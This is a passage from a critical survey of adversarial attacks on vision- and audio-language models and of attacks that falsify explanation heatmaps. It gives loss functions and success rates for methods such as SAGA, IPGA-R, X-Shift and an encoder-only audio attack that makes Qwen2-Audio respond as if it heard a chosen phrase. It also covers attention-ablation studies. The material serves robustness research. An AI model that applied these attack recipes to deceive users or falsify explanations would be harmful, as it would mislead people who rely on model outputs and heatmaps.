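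Attacks on random regions also reduced attention to the original hotspot. A drop in attention to a region therefore doesn't show that the attacker targeted that region, or that the drop changed the output. SAGA's loss pulls the image towards a new caption, so attention may move only because the image now appears to contain something else.

SAGA succeeded more often than the other four attacks on all 14 models tested. Its success rate was 35% on Gemini 3 Pro, against 25% for the next-best attack, and 12% on GPT-5.6 Luna, against 9%. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the new description as similar enough to the target caption.

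Attention explains only a small part of this advantage. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best earlier attack succeeded 36% of the time. SAGA's schedule reached 47.2% with randomly chosen regions, 46.2% with the least attended regions and 49% with the most attended ones. The schedule therefore accounts for about 11 of the 13 points gained. On Qwen3.8 27B, using the most attended regions instead of random ones raised the success rate by two points. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on each rate is about three points either way, so the differences between region choices are too small to be strong evidence that attention helps.

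The order of the regions seems to matter more, at least on some models. When the same regions were used in reverse, random or repeating order, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 63% to between 46% and 51%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the order made almost no difference. Since SAGA's regions also grow over time, the benefit may come from moving from small regions to large ones rather than from following attention.

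SAGA also lowers accuracy on ordinary questions. On 100 questions from VQAv2, average accuracy across four models fell from 71.3% to 44.3%. Two earlier attacks that choose regions at random lowered it to 46.9% and 47.3%, so most of the drop doesn't depend on using an attention map.

### Changing what the tokens contain

Some attacks control the output without including an attention term in their loss function. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets the Q-Former, a component that some models place between the image encoder and the language model. Each of its 32 learned queries uses attention to gather information from the image and produces one vector for the language model.

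The attack makes these vectors match a false statement, such as one that gives the wrong colour for a pedestrian's coat. A variant called IPGA-R aims to alter one answer and preserve the rest. It lets the three vectors most similar to the statement change freely and penalises changes to the other 29.

Cao and colleagues tested this on 1,065 images, each with a target question and an unrelated one. They kept only cases where all five open models had answered both questions correctly, so accuracy on the unrelated questions started at 100%. The table compares IPGA-R with Chain-of-Attack, an earlier method that works on the embeddings of image and text encoders. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

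| Model | Chain-of-Attack: target answer produced | Chain-of-Attack: unrelated answers still correct | IPGA-R: target answer produced | IPGA-R: unrelated answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.7% | 60.9% | 83.3% | 85.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.8% | 70.1% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.7% | 65.8% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 61.2% | 64.6% | 65.5% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.6% | 74.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

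IPGA-R produces the false answer slightly more often on most models and damages other answers much less. It also transfers to the two LLaVA models, which have no Q-Former, although Cao and colleagues made each perturbation with the same image encoder as the model under attack. Without a shared encoder, the attack was far weaker, producing the target answer 16.6% of the time on GPT-4 and 8.2% on Gemini 2.5.

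One of their examples shows that an attention map may reveal little about such an attack. The perturbation was meant to turn a brown house red. Afterwards, the vector most similar to "red" came from a query that attended to the house, and the one most similar to "snowsuit" from a query that attended to a boy's clothing. Both queries attended to the right places, but the similarity to "red" had doubled from 0.18 to 0.36. X-Shift does roughly the reverse, moving the explanation map while keeping the prediction. However, the example is only one picture, and the map shows attention inside the Q-Former, not the language model.

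An attack on sound goes further by replacing the content of a whole recording as far as the encoder is concerned. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, made Qwen2-Audio respond as if it had heard a chosen phrase such as "Hey Qwen". They generated a recording of the phrase with synthetic speech and passed it through the encoder. They then searched for a single perturbation that would give any other recording nearly the same encoder output, by minimising

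$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(1-\cos(e_t,g_t)\big)$$

where eₜ is the encoder's vector for frame t of the altered recording and gₜ is its vector for the same frame of the target phrase. Matching each frame separately preserves the order of the sounds, which a single average over the recording would lose.

The search took 30,000 steps and used no gradients from the language model. Ziv and colleagues trained a separate perturbation for each of three phrases, using one speech collection. They then tested each perturbation on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections, with new speakers and accents. Average success across the test sets ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%, depending on the phrase. A trial succeeded only if the transcription matched the phrase exactly, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing.

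The perturbation was small, limited to 0.02 on a waveform between −1 and 1. Hussain and colleagues allowed perturbations 15 to 50 times as large when they attacked VideoLLaMA 2, although they needed only wrong answers, not a particular phrase. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since Qwen2-Audio has no visual input to use when the audio is corrupted. The attack on Qwen2-Audio determined what the language model produced by controlling the encoder's output, without trying to steer the language model's attention. Ziv and colleagues did not examine the attention maps, but if the encoder's output closely matches that of a real "Hey Qwen", the language model's attention should be similar too.

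## Attacks that move the explanation map and keep the prediction

An attacker may want a model to give the right answer with a misleading heatmap. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) gives the example of software that correctly detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray but highlights an irrelevant part of the image. A radiologist might then doubt a correct diagnosis or misread the evidence for it.

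These attacks are designed to change the explanation map while keeping the prediction the same, so unchanged accuracy is not a finding about the model. The experiments can show how far the map moves under this constraint, but only if the prediction did stay the same.

### Early attacks on image classifiers

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced the problem for maps based on gradients, which colour each pixel by how strongly the score of the predicted class responds to it. With I as the map and D as a measure of the difference between two maps, the attacker solves

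$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and the same predicted class}$$

Their attack takes 300 gradient steps that increase D. It then picks the image with the largest D among those produced along the way that still have the original label.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on 512 ImageNet photos that a small convolutional network classified correctly. Every photo kept its label, and the network's confidence hardly changed. In one case the map moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Random noise also changed the maps a lot. When the researchers shifted every pixel value up or down by 8 at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in that group. The noise mostly preserved the overall shape of the map, whereas the optimised attacks could move its centre. Without a comparison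 with noise, a low overlap between top pixels is therefore weak evidence of a successful attack.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. Their loss is

$$L=\|h(x+\delta)-h_{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|^2$$

where h is the map, g is the network's output for all classes, and γ sets how strongly the attack protects that output. They could, for example, give a photo of a dog the map of a photo of a cat. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. Every image kept its label, and the output typically changed by only about 0.001.

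Their explanation is geometric. All the images that get the same score from the network form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface curves sharply, a small step along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient. Suppose an image had only two pixels, and the images with equal scores lay on a circle of radius 0.1. A step of 0.1 along the circle would turn the gradient by one radian, or 57 degrees. On a circle of radius 10, the same step would turn it by about half a degree. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version of this for gradients scaled to length 1:

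$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,p_0)$$

d is the distance between the two images along the surface, and λ_max is the largest curvature in the area. Attention weights can change without affecting the output because their effects cancel. The reason is different for a gradient map, which describes only how the network responds to tiny changes around one image.

Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that the gradient method works correctly on both images even though the map moves, because it measures the network's sensitivity at each image and that sensitivity has changed. On this view, the network is the fragile part, and readers are wrong to treat the map as a stable account of the evidence for the prediction.

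Attackers who can interfere with training can do more than alter inputs. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) also lists data poisoning, backdoors and manipulated models.

### A simple attack compared with noise

An attacker may not need gradients. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) find the class that the model ranks second for an image. They then take a photo that the model confidently assigns to that class, use an explanation method to find the photo's most important pixel values, and blend those values faintly into the original image. This takes one step and requires only the model's predictions and explanations.

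The table shows results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a method that compares an image with reference images and traces the difference in output back to the pixels. Pesce and colleagues selected 10% of the important features and gave them a weight of 6% in the blend. They measured the change in the map as the sum of absolute differences relative to the size of the original map, so the change can exceed 100%.

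| Model | Change in map: attack | Change in map: noise | Change in confidence: attack | Change in confidence: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33 points | 0.93 points |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41 points | 0.46 points |

On ResNet-18, the attack changes the explanation map only slightly more than Gaussian noise does, and sometimes less when fewer pixels are altered. On the transformer, it changes the map about twice as much as noise does. Part of that difference may be because the attack changes the images more visibly, since the noisy images remained slightly more similar to the originals.

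### How X-Shift works

Babadi and Karimipour's attack, X-Shift, targets the image encoder CLIP. To classify a photo, CLIP compares the vector of the photo's class token with the vectors of text prompts such as "cat" and "bench", and picks the closest prompt. The study's explanation maps instead show how similar the vector of each image patch is to the vector of a text prompt.

The prediction and the map come from different vectors. In CLIP's vision transformers, the final patch vectors don't feed into the class token, whose last update uses the patches' hidden states from the previous layer. An attacker who changes pixels will usually affect both the prediction and the map, but this separation makes it possible to change one much more than the other. It also means that the map isn't a direct record of how CLIP reached its prediction.

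X-Shift minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The main ones are

$$L_{\text{map}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in\text{top }K}s_i+\frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin\text{top }K}s_i$$

$$L_{\text{label}}=-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot t_y)}{\sum_c\exp(z\cdot t_c)}$$

where sᵢ is the similarity between patch i and a word chosen by the attacker, such as "ground", and P is the number of patches. The class token's vector is z, the vector of prompt c is t_c, and y is the original label. The map loss raises the word's similarity to K patches and lowers it elsewhere. The label loss keeps the class token close to the original prompt.

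A margin loss penalises every patch where the attacker's word doesn't score higher than every other word by a set amount. The remaining loss is supposed to sharpen the map, but as printed it is the map's negative entropy. That is lowest when all patches have equal weight, so minimising it would flatten the map. The effect is probably small either way, because patch similarities that differ by 0.1 give weights that differ by only about 10% after the softmax.

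The attack also limits how many pixel values it changes. Unlike Ghorbani and colleagues' method, it has no final step that rejects images whose label has changed. The label loss only makes such a change less likely. In the implementation, this loss has an extra factor of 0.01, while the map loss has a weight of 20.

### How far CLIP's maps moved

Babadi and Karimipour tested three versions of CLIP on three sets of photos. They selected the patches with the highest similarity before and after the attack, then divided the number of patches that appeared in both groups by the number that appeared in at least one. This overlap ranges from 0, when the groups share no patches, to 1, when they are identical. If the groups share a fraction f of their patches, the overlap is f/(2 − f), and the fourth column uses this formula to give the approximate shares.

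| Photos | Version of CLIP | Overlap | Top patches kept | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 0.487 | 65% | 0.004 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 0.450 | 62% | 0.004 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 0.551 | 71% | 0.000 |
| Flickr30k | ViT-B/16 | 0.841 | 91% | 0.000 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 0.867 | 93% | 0.000 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 0.727 | 84% | 0.000 |
| MS-COCO | ViT-B/16 | 0.611 | 76% | 0.000 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 0.556 | 71% | 0.000 |
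| | ViT-L/14 | 0.583 | 74% | 0.000 |

Even in the strongest case, more than 60% of the top patches stayed in the top group. On Flickr30k the figure was 84% to 93%, a modest shift. In a separate test on all three versions of CLIP, the rank correlation between the clean and altered maps was 0.77 to 0.84 when each attack was used on the version it was made for, so most patches roughly kept their place in the ranking.

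Babadi and Karimipour include no comparison with random noise. Gradient maps and patch similarities may respond differently to noise, but given the results of Ghorbani et al. and Pesce et al., one can't assume that the optimisation causes the whole shift.

It is also unclear whether the paper's overlap figures describe the map that a user would look at. The paper defines overlap using the map for a "target concept", and elsewhere it uses "target" for the attacker's word. If it means the same here, the figures show how the map for "ground" changed in a photo that CLIP still labels "bench". A user who wanted to know why CLIP chose "bench" would look at the map for "bench".

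### An ablation that contradicts its description

To find out which losses matter, Babadi and Karimipour ran the attack with some of them removed.

| Version | Overlap | Largest change in probability | Similarity to the attacker's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.7857 | 0.000066 | 0.2406 |
| Map loss only | 0.8182 | 0.000060 | 0.2405 |
| Label and margin losses only | 0.7241 | 0.000540 | 0.2364 |

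The paper states that the map loss alone shifts the explanation map most and that the version without this loss hardly moves it. By the paper's own definition of overlap, the order is reversed. The paper also states that removing the label and margin losses raised the change in probability almost tenfold, but its table shows the high value for the version that kept those losses.

The map loss may produce little movement. The formula suggests that the K patches are the ones that already match the attacker's word best. If so, the loss raises the patches at the top of the map and lowers the rest, which strengthens the existing pattern and does little to change which patches are on top. The margin loss, by contrast, promotes the attacker's word in every patch, so the version without the map loss is not a pure test of preserving the prediction.

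The differences are too small to support much of a conclusion either way. The three overlaps exactly match what a single image would give if the clean and altered maps shared 44, 45 and 42 of their top 50 patches. So the ablation probably compares one image per version, with differences of only one to three patches.

### Whether CLIP's predictions held

The very small changes in probability are weaker evidence that the label stayed the same than they appear, because they depend on how the probabilities are calculated. CLIP's usual softmax first divides the similarities by a temperature, about 0.01 in the released models. The label loss in X-Shift omits this division.

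Suppose an image's similarities to two prompts are 0.25 and 0.24. Without the temperature, the probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.4975, so an attack that swaps the similarities changes the label but shifts each probability by only 0.005. With a temperature of 0.01, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the same swap shifts each by 0.46. With more prompts and no temperature, the probabilities are smaller, and an even smaller shift can change the label.

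Babadi and Karimipour's comparison with ordinary attacks suggests that their reported probabilities also omit the temperature. The comparison covers one example for each of two versions of CLIP, and it is the only test where they state explicitly whether the label changed. The one-step attacks in the table move each pixel once along the gradient, and the other ordinary attacks use projected gradient descent.

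| Attack | ViT-L/14: overlap | ViT-L/14: change in probability | ViT-B/32: overlap | ViT-B/32: change in probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, targeted | 0.181 | 0.0015 | 0.385 | 0.0014 | changed |
| One step, untargeted | 0.195 | 0.0016 | 0.059 | 0.0014 | changed |
| Projected gradient, targeted | 0.153 | 0.0061 | 0.125 | 0.0041 | changed |
| Projected gradient, untargeted | 0.181 | 0.0045 | 0.059 | 0.0029 | changed |
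| X-Shift | 0.225 | 0.0003 | 0.500 | 0.0003 | kept |

Some attacks changed the label while shifting the largest probability by as little as 0.0014, so the change of 0.004 on ImageNet doesn't establish that the labels held there. For the two smaller versions of CLIP, the cosine similarity between the clean and altered class-token vectors on the same photos was only about 0.81, an angle of 36 degrees. Labels on Flickr30k and MS-COCO probably held more often, since the probabilities changed by less than 0.0005, but checking this would require counting the preserved labels.

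In the same comparison, all four ordinary attacks moved the map further than X-Shift on both versions of CLIP, which undermines the claim that ordinary attacks can't shift explanations the way X-Shift does. They didn't keep the label, but they weren't designed to. They also had a perturbation budget of 128/255, compared with 4/255 for X-Shift, so the test doesn't show which kind of attack moves a map more efficiently.

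X-Shift shows that small changes to an image can shift CLIP's patch similarities, sometimes while the label stays the same. Babadi and Karimipour also show example images in which three other kinds of heatmap change, but they don't measure those changes, and they warn that these heatmaps are diffuse on CLIP even without an attack. They didn't measure attention weights or attack a model that generates answers, so X-Shift provides no direct evidence about attention in multimodal language models.

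### Misleading maps of sound

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, applied the same idea to detectors of computer-generated music. These classifiers label a recording as real or fake, and are not language models that answer questions about it. They used 100 recordings and three detectors: the convolutional network VGGish and two networks that use attention, AST and SpecTTTra.

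The maps show which times and frequencies in a recording matter for the label. Kitłowski and colleagues made them with Grad-CAM and with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the spectrogram.

Their attack adds a limit based on human hearing. A loud sound can hide a quieter one at a similar frequency, so the amount of noise a listener would miss depends on the recording. With T(x) as the estimated threshold of hearing at each frequency, in decibels, and F(δ) as the spectrum of the added noise, the penalty is

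$$L_{\text{audible}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;20\log_{10}|F(\delta)|-T(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

If the threshold is 30 decibels at some frequency, noise at 28 decibels adds no penalty there, and noise at 35 decibels adds a penalty of 25. The attack combines this penalty with two other losses, one that makes the altered map less similar to the original and one that discourages a change of label. *Adversarial XAI Attack*, the documentation for the code, lists a default noise limit of 0.01. Hussain and colleagues allowed noise 30 to 100 times as large when they attacked VideoLLaMA 2.

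The noise may be audible in some cases. Kitłowski and colleagues used automatic measures of sound quality, which are less convincing than listening tests. On one of these, PEAQ, 0 means a listener would notice no difference and −2 means the difference would be slightly annoying. The hearing-based attack's median score was −0.41 for VGGish, −2.00 for AST and −2.55 for SpecTTTra. On the two attention-based detectors, a version of X-Shift adapted to sound scored slightly better, although it has no hearing-based penalty. The hearing-based attack did better than X-Shift on most of the other measures, and ordinary projected gradient descent did worse than both on all of them.

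### Ranking the detectors

Kitłowski and colleagues combine the shift in the map, the label and the sound quality into one score for each recording:

$$\text{fragility}=\left(1-\frac{C+T}{2}\right)\times\mathbf{1}[\text{label unchanged}]\times Q$$

C is the cosine similarity between the original and altered maps, T is the overlap between their most important parts, and Q is the sound quality from 0 to 1. If C is 0.6, T is 0.2 and Q is 0.9, the score is 0.54. If the label changes, the score is 0 no matter how far the map has moved.

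This rule gives an attack no credit for changing the label, which is an improvement on reporting average probabilities. But the attack only penalises label changes, and the paper doesn't report how many labels stayed the same. A low score could mean a stable map, a changed label or poor sound.

The study ranks nine combinations of detector and attack, with rank 1 the most fragile. AST had an average rank of 3.00, VGGish 4.17 and SpecTTTra 7.83. SpecTTTra was consistently the hardest to manipulate by this measure, since taking the last three places every time would give an average of 8. The gap between AST and VGGish is less certain because VGGish's ranks varied by almost a full place. Ranks also don't show how large the shifts were.

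Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that attention-based detectors are easier to steer than convolutional ones, because the attention-based detectors' maps tended to shift in a common direction under the hearing-based attack. However, the two attention-based detectors, SpecTTTra and AST, are at opposite ends of the ranking, so it doesn't support a general rule. The researchers suggest that SpecTTTra resists because it tracks patterns over long stretches of time, but AST can also combine information from across a recording.

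The type of music may also affect the size of the shift. The ten recordings with the largest shifts had more high-frequency energy and denser sound, as in rock and electronic music, while the ten with the smallest had more silence and larger differences in volume. This fits the hearing-based limit, because dense music can hide more noise. However, twenty recordings are a small sample.

### When the answer changes, the map may follow

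In the reverse case, an attacker aims for a wrong answer and doesn't constrain the map. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked whether models that first select the relevant part of an image are harder to fool. They attacked two models that answer questions about pictures: MCB, which won a competition in 2016, and N2NMN, which assembles a different network for each question. Both compute an attention map over the image and use it to choose an answer.

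The attack raises the probability of a chosen wrong answer, and its loss function has no term for attention. It succeeded on both models for all 100 hand-picked combinations of image, question and plausible wrong answer, so attention gave no protection against it.

Xu and colleagues show the maps for three of the images. In one, both models focused on a stop sign before the attack. Afterward they focused on a street sign and described it as a one-way sign, probably because both kinds of sign are long metal plates. In another, attention moved from railway tracks to windows that resembled those of a bus. The maps changed along with the answers, even though no loss targeted the maps.

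Three examples don't show how often this happens, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure the shifts. The examples don't show that the shift caused the wrong answers either, because the attack also changed the image features that the map selects. Still, these older models probably had fewer ways to bypass a misdirected map than a transformer with hundreds of attention heads.

Their attack on DenseCap, a model that draws boxes around parts of an image and describes each one, showed instead that a model can locate objects correctly and still describe them wrongly. The attack aimed to keep the correct boxes but give each the same false caption. It failed on only 17 of 5,000 image-caption pairs, if success means that at least one of the five most confident captions resembled the target. In one picture, DenseCap still found the plates but called each of them "a window on a building".

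The attacks' success depended more on the question than on the image. For nine of ten question-answer pairs, Xu and colleagues could alter any of 5,000 images to get the wrong answer they wanted. For the tenth, the attack failed on every image. When the target made no sense as an answer, such as "partly" for "What animal is next to the man?", the success rate fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. The models had learned which answers usually go with which questions, and changing the image rarely overcame that.

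A newer attack is designed to control both the prediction and the map. In *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, Zheng, Li and Liu (2026) use the attention of one image transformer to create altered images, then test them on other classifiers. The attack's success rate was 79.4% on the transformer ViT-B and 49.7% on the convolutional network ResNet-50. Successful attacks also produced a coherent map that seemed to justify the wrong label. These maps may be accurate, although Zheng and colleagues call them false, because the model may have relied on the highlighted region when it gave the wrong label. Removing that region from the altered image and rerunning the model would help test this.

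## Removing attention, image regions or a whole input

An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on part of the input by removing that part and asking the question again. In the open model LLaVA-1.5, blocking all attention from the text to the image lowered accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 61.9% to 29.9%. But when another team masked certain image tokens that draw a lot of attention, performance hardly changed. Accuracy can therefore depend heavily on attention to the image as a whole, but very little on some high-attention tokens.

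### Editing one attention map

In an early test in *TAB*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) edited a 12-head attention layer in CLIP4IDC, an existing model that compares two pictures and describes what has changed. The captions stayed the same when they set the attention to zero and when they pointed it at the object that had changed.

They then rebuilt the layer with a single head and removed the residual connection around it, so visual information could reach the language model only through that head's attention weights. With the weights set to zero, the model described every pair of pictures as unchanged. When its captions were wrong, the researchers replaced the weights with a map of where the change really was. On real photographs, this raised the share of correctly named objects from 88.9% to 91.5%, correcting just under a quarter of the errors.

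The zero-attention result follows from the design, because a model that receives nothing from the pictures has to give every pair the same caption. The gain in object names is better evidence that attention affects the content of the caption, since the map supplies only a location and the model still has to name what is there. On most tests, the rebuilt model's captions were about as good as CLIP4IDC's, so the bottleneck didn't make them much worse.

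Most multimodal language models have no such bottleneck, so editing a single layer reveals little about them.

### Blocking attention from text to image

Later experiments usually block attention instead of redrawing it. In this method, called attention knockout, the experimenter sets chosen attention logits to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero and raises all the others. If the image had 30% of a token's attention, blocking it multiplies every other weight by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Removing the image this way therefore also amplifies the text.

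Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derived an approximation for how much a word's score falls when one head loses its attention to a set of tokens R:

$$\Delta(R)\approx\frac{\sum_{j\in R}A_j\,(G_j-\bar{G})}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

Aⱼ is the weight on token j, Gⱼ measures how strongly the word's score responds to that weight, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average of G over all tokens. Suppose the image tokens have a total weight of 0.3 and a G of 5, and the text tokens have 0.7 and a G of 1. Then Ḡ is 2.2, and blocking the image tokens lowers the score by 1.2. If the text tokens also had a G of 5, the score wouldn't fall, even though the head gave the image 30% of its attention. When blocking has no effect, the reason may be that the text tokens already contain the same evidence.

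In *ViCA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from text to image in different groups of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers. They first disabled attention to the image in one layer at a time and measured how much the output probabilities changed. From these measurements they selected eight layers: 0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14. The table shows accuracy on GQA, TextVQA (questions about writing in pictures) and POPE (questions about whether an object is present).

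| Layers in which text can attend to the image | GQA | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 61.9% | 58.2% | 86.8% |
| The eight selected layers | 54.4% | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| The other 24 | 44.8% | 45.4% | 70.4% |
| None | 29.9% | 29.9% | 50.3% |

The POPE score of 50.3% is about what guessing would give on yes-or-no questions, so the model had lost the image entirely. The table also shows that the two groups of layers can compensate for each other. On POPE, blocking the 24 layers lowers the score by 0.7 points and blocking the eight lowers it by 16.4, but blocking all 32 lowers it by 36.5, more than twice the sum of the separate losses. The 24 layers can therefore preserve much of the score when the eight are blocked, which a test that blocked only the 24 would not show.

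An attack on attention in a few layers can fail for the same reason, even if it changes attention in those layers as intended.

### Damage from the removal itself

Blocking attention can also lower accuracy because it produces hidden states that never occurred in training. Later layers may malfunction as a result, even if all the necessary evidence reaches them. Liu and colleagues' comparisons with and without retraining suggest that this is a serious problem.

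Freezing the feed-forward updates of the image tokens, so that the feed-forward networks no longer changed those tokens from layer to layer, lowered GQA accuracy from 61.9% to 39.6%. After retraining with the updates frozen, accuracy was 62.0%. Nearly all of the 22-point loss had come from abruptly changing a model trained with the updates, not from losing information that only the updates could provide. Restricting attention to the eight selected layers gave a similar result, with GQA accuracy of 54.4% before retraining and 62.7% after.

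Retraining also has a drawback, because the retrained model may have learned a new way to solve the task. Good performance after retraining shows that some model can do the task without the missing part, but the original model may still have depended on it. An attacker faces the original model, which is not retrained to repair the damage, so the lower figures obtained without retraining are a better guide to what an attack could achieve.

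### Which layers matter

In other blocking experiments, some layers also mattered more than others, but the location of the important layers varied. In *Nüwa* (2026), blocking attention from text to image in layers 0 to 7 cut GQA accuracy from 61.9% to 39.4%, and blocking deeper layers did less harm. On tasks that require finding a described object in a picture, blocking did severe damage at every depth, particularly in layers 8 to 23. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) instead made the image tokens skip small groups of layers. This hurt LLaVA most around layer 8, InternVL2 around layer 12 and LLaVA-OneVision around layer 16, and did no harm at the beginning or end of the network.

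The width of the blocked region probably explains some of the disagreement. A model can recover from losing two or three early layers by taking in the image slightly later, but losing eight is harder to recover from. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) concludes from dropping image tokens at different depths that they matter most in early layers, while *DeepInsert* (2025) concludes from attention weights that they matter only after the first few. Liu and colleagues found important layers at both 0 to 1 and 7 to 11, so each description is partly right.

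None of these experiments suggests that the last layers matter much for ordinary questions. This fits with Hussain and colleagues' failed attacks on the last ten layers of VideoLLaMA 2, although that model also processes sound and may differ from LLaVA.

Visual information can also reach an answer through earlier text that attended to the image. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) tested this by asking vision-language models several questions about one image in a single prompt. The researchers blocked the earlier questions from attending to the image, but let the later question attend to both the image and the earlier questions' text. Accuracy still fell in all 14 models, by 1.8 points overall. The drop confirms that text can carry visual information to later text, and it is small because the later question could still attend to the image directly.

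### Necessary heads and steerable heads

Experimenters can block individual heads as well as layers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) removed the ten heads that contributed most to vision in PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, and the model's captions became measurably worse. With 50 heads removed, the captions relied heavily on generic phrases.

Such a result needs a comparison with other heads, which Kadir and Sonntag (2026) made in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways by how much attention each gave to the part of a picture that a question was about, and took the top 100 from each ranking. They then tested whether the model depended on those heads and, separately, whether redirecting them could change its answers.

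To test necessity, they blocked the chosen heads from attending to the image while the model answered a four-way question about a photo. Blocking the two most necessary sets lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.12, after subtracting the effect of the same block on an unrelated photo. Blocking random sets from the same layers had almost no effect. Even blocking 200 or 400 random heads lowered the probability by at most 0.025, so the remaining heads could evidently supply nearly everything the answer required.

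The steering test used four photos in a grid and forced the chosen heads to attend either to the correct photo or to a wrong one. Each set's steering score was the difference in the probability of the correct answer between these two conditions. None of the 12 chosen sets scored significantly better than random heads from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing against only one, as some earlier studies did, could have supported almost any conclusion.

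An experimenter, and perhaps an attacker, can therefore steer an answer through heads that the model doesn't normally need. If an attack moves attention and the answer changes, this shows that attention can influence the answer, but the original answer may have depended on other heads. The steering in this experiment added 10,000 to the attention logits of one photo and subtracted 10,000 from those of the others, which left the chosen heads with no attention for the other photos or the question. A perturbation within a small budget is unlikely to push attention that far.

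### Attention sinks

Some image tokens draw a lot of attention whatever the question. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that these tokens have extremely large values in a few fixed elements of their hidden states. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, these are elements 1415 and 2533. The language model's start token, a well-known attention sink, has large values in the same two. This suggests that LLaVA inherited the behaviour from the language model it was built on.

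LLaVA's performance hardly changed when Kang and colleagues blocked the text from attending to these visual sinks, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens. They also measured the length of the vector that each token adds to the output, and the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens.

The sinks lie mostly in the background, but so do image tokens in general. In one set of photos, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In another set, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

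Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the sinks' attention to the other image tokens, in proportion to the attention those tokens already had. Doing this only in heads selected for their focus on the image raised LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they used.

A score of zero on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so missing evidence can't be the cause. A more likely explanation is that the redistribution also took attention from sinks in the text, including the start token. Suppose a head that deals with grammar gives 80% of its attention to the start token and 2% to ordinary image tokens. Moving 60% of the start token's share to those image tokens raises their share from 2% to 50%. The head's output, which barely depended on the image before, now contains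 a lot of visual information that later layers weren't trained to handle from that head.

Sinks make total attention a poor measure of how much visual evidence a model uses. Hussain and colleagues' average for VideoLLaMA 2 includes all the video tokens, so part of the 13% fall in video attention may have come from sinks and had almost no effect on the answer.

### Dropping image tokens

Engineers often remove image tokens to make models faster, a technique called token pruning. Benchmarks of this technique also measure how removing image tokens affects accuracy. Liu and colleagues collected results for LLaVA-1.5 with 64 image tokens instead of 576. The pruning methods PDrop and HiRED use attention to decide which tokens to keep.

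| Benchmark | All 576 tokens | PDrop, 64 tokens | HiRED, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 69.5% | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| TextVQA | 58.2% | 50.6% | 44.2% |
| GQA | 61.9% | 47.5% | 54.6% |
| POPE | 86.8% | 55.9% | 73.6% |

With PDrop, accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, falls by half a point, while accuracy on POPE falls by 31 points, nearly to the level of guessing. The model, the pruning method and the number of tokens are the same, so the difference must come from the questions. Many science questions can be answered from the text or a rough impression of the picture, but finding a particular object requires the tokens that show it. An attack that damaged the image just as badly would therefore barely lower accuracy on ScienceQA.

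Benchmarks designed to test vision can have the same weakness. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan and Walter, 2026) removed a large share of the image tokens in open models and found that performance on a widely used hallucination benchmark fell very slightly. The drop on POPE in the table shows that the effect depends on how many tokens remain and how they are chosen.

Pruning by attention can also fail because the attention map comes from the wrong layer. *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) compared pairs of questions about different objects in the same picture. Attention hardly distinguished between the two objects in early layers, but by layer 14 it focused on a boat for one question and grass for the other. No single layer was best for every input, so a method that always uses the same one will sometimes discard the evidence needed to answer.

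### Masking parts of the picture

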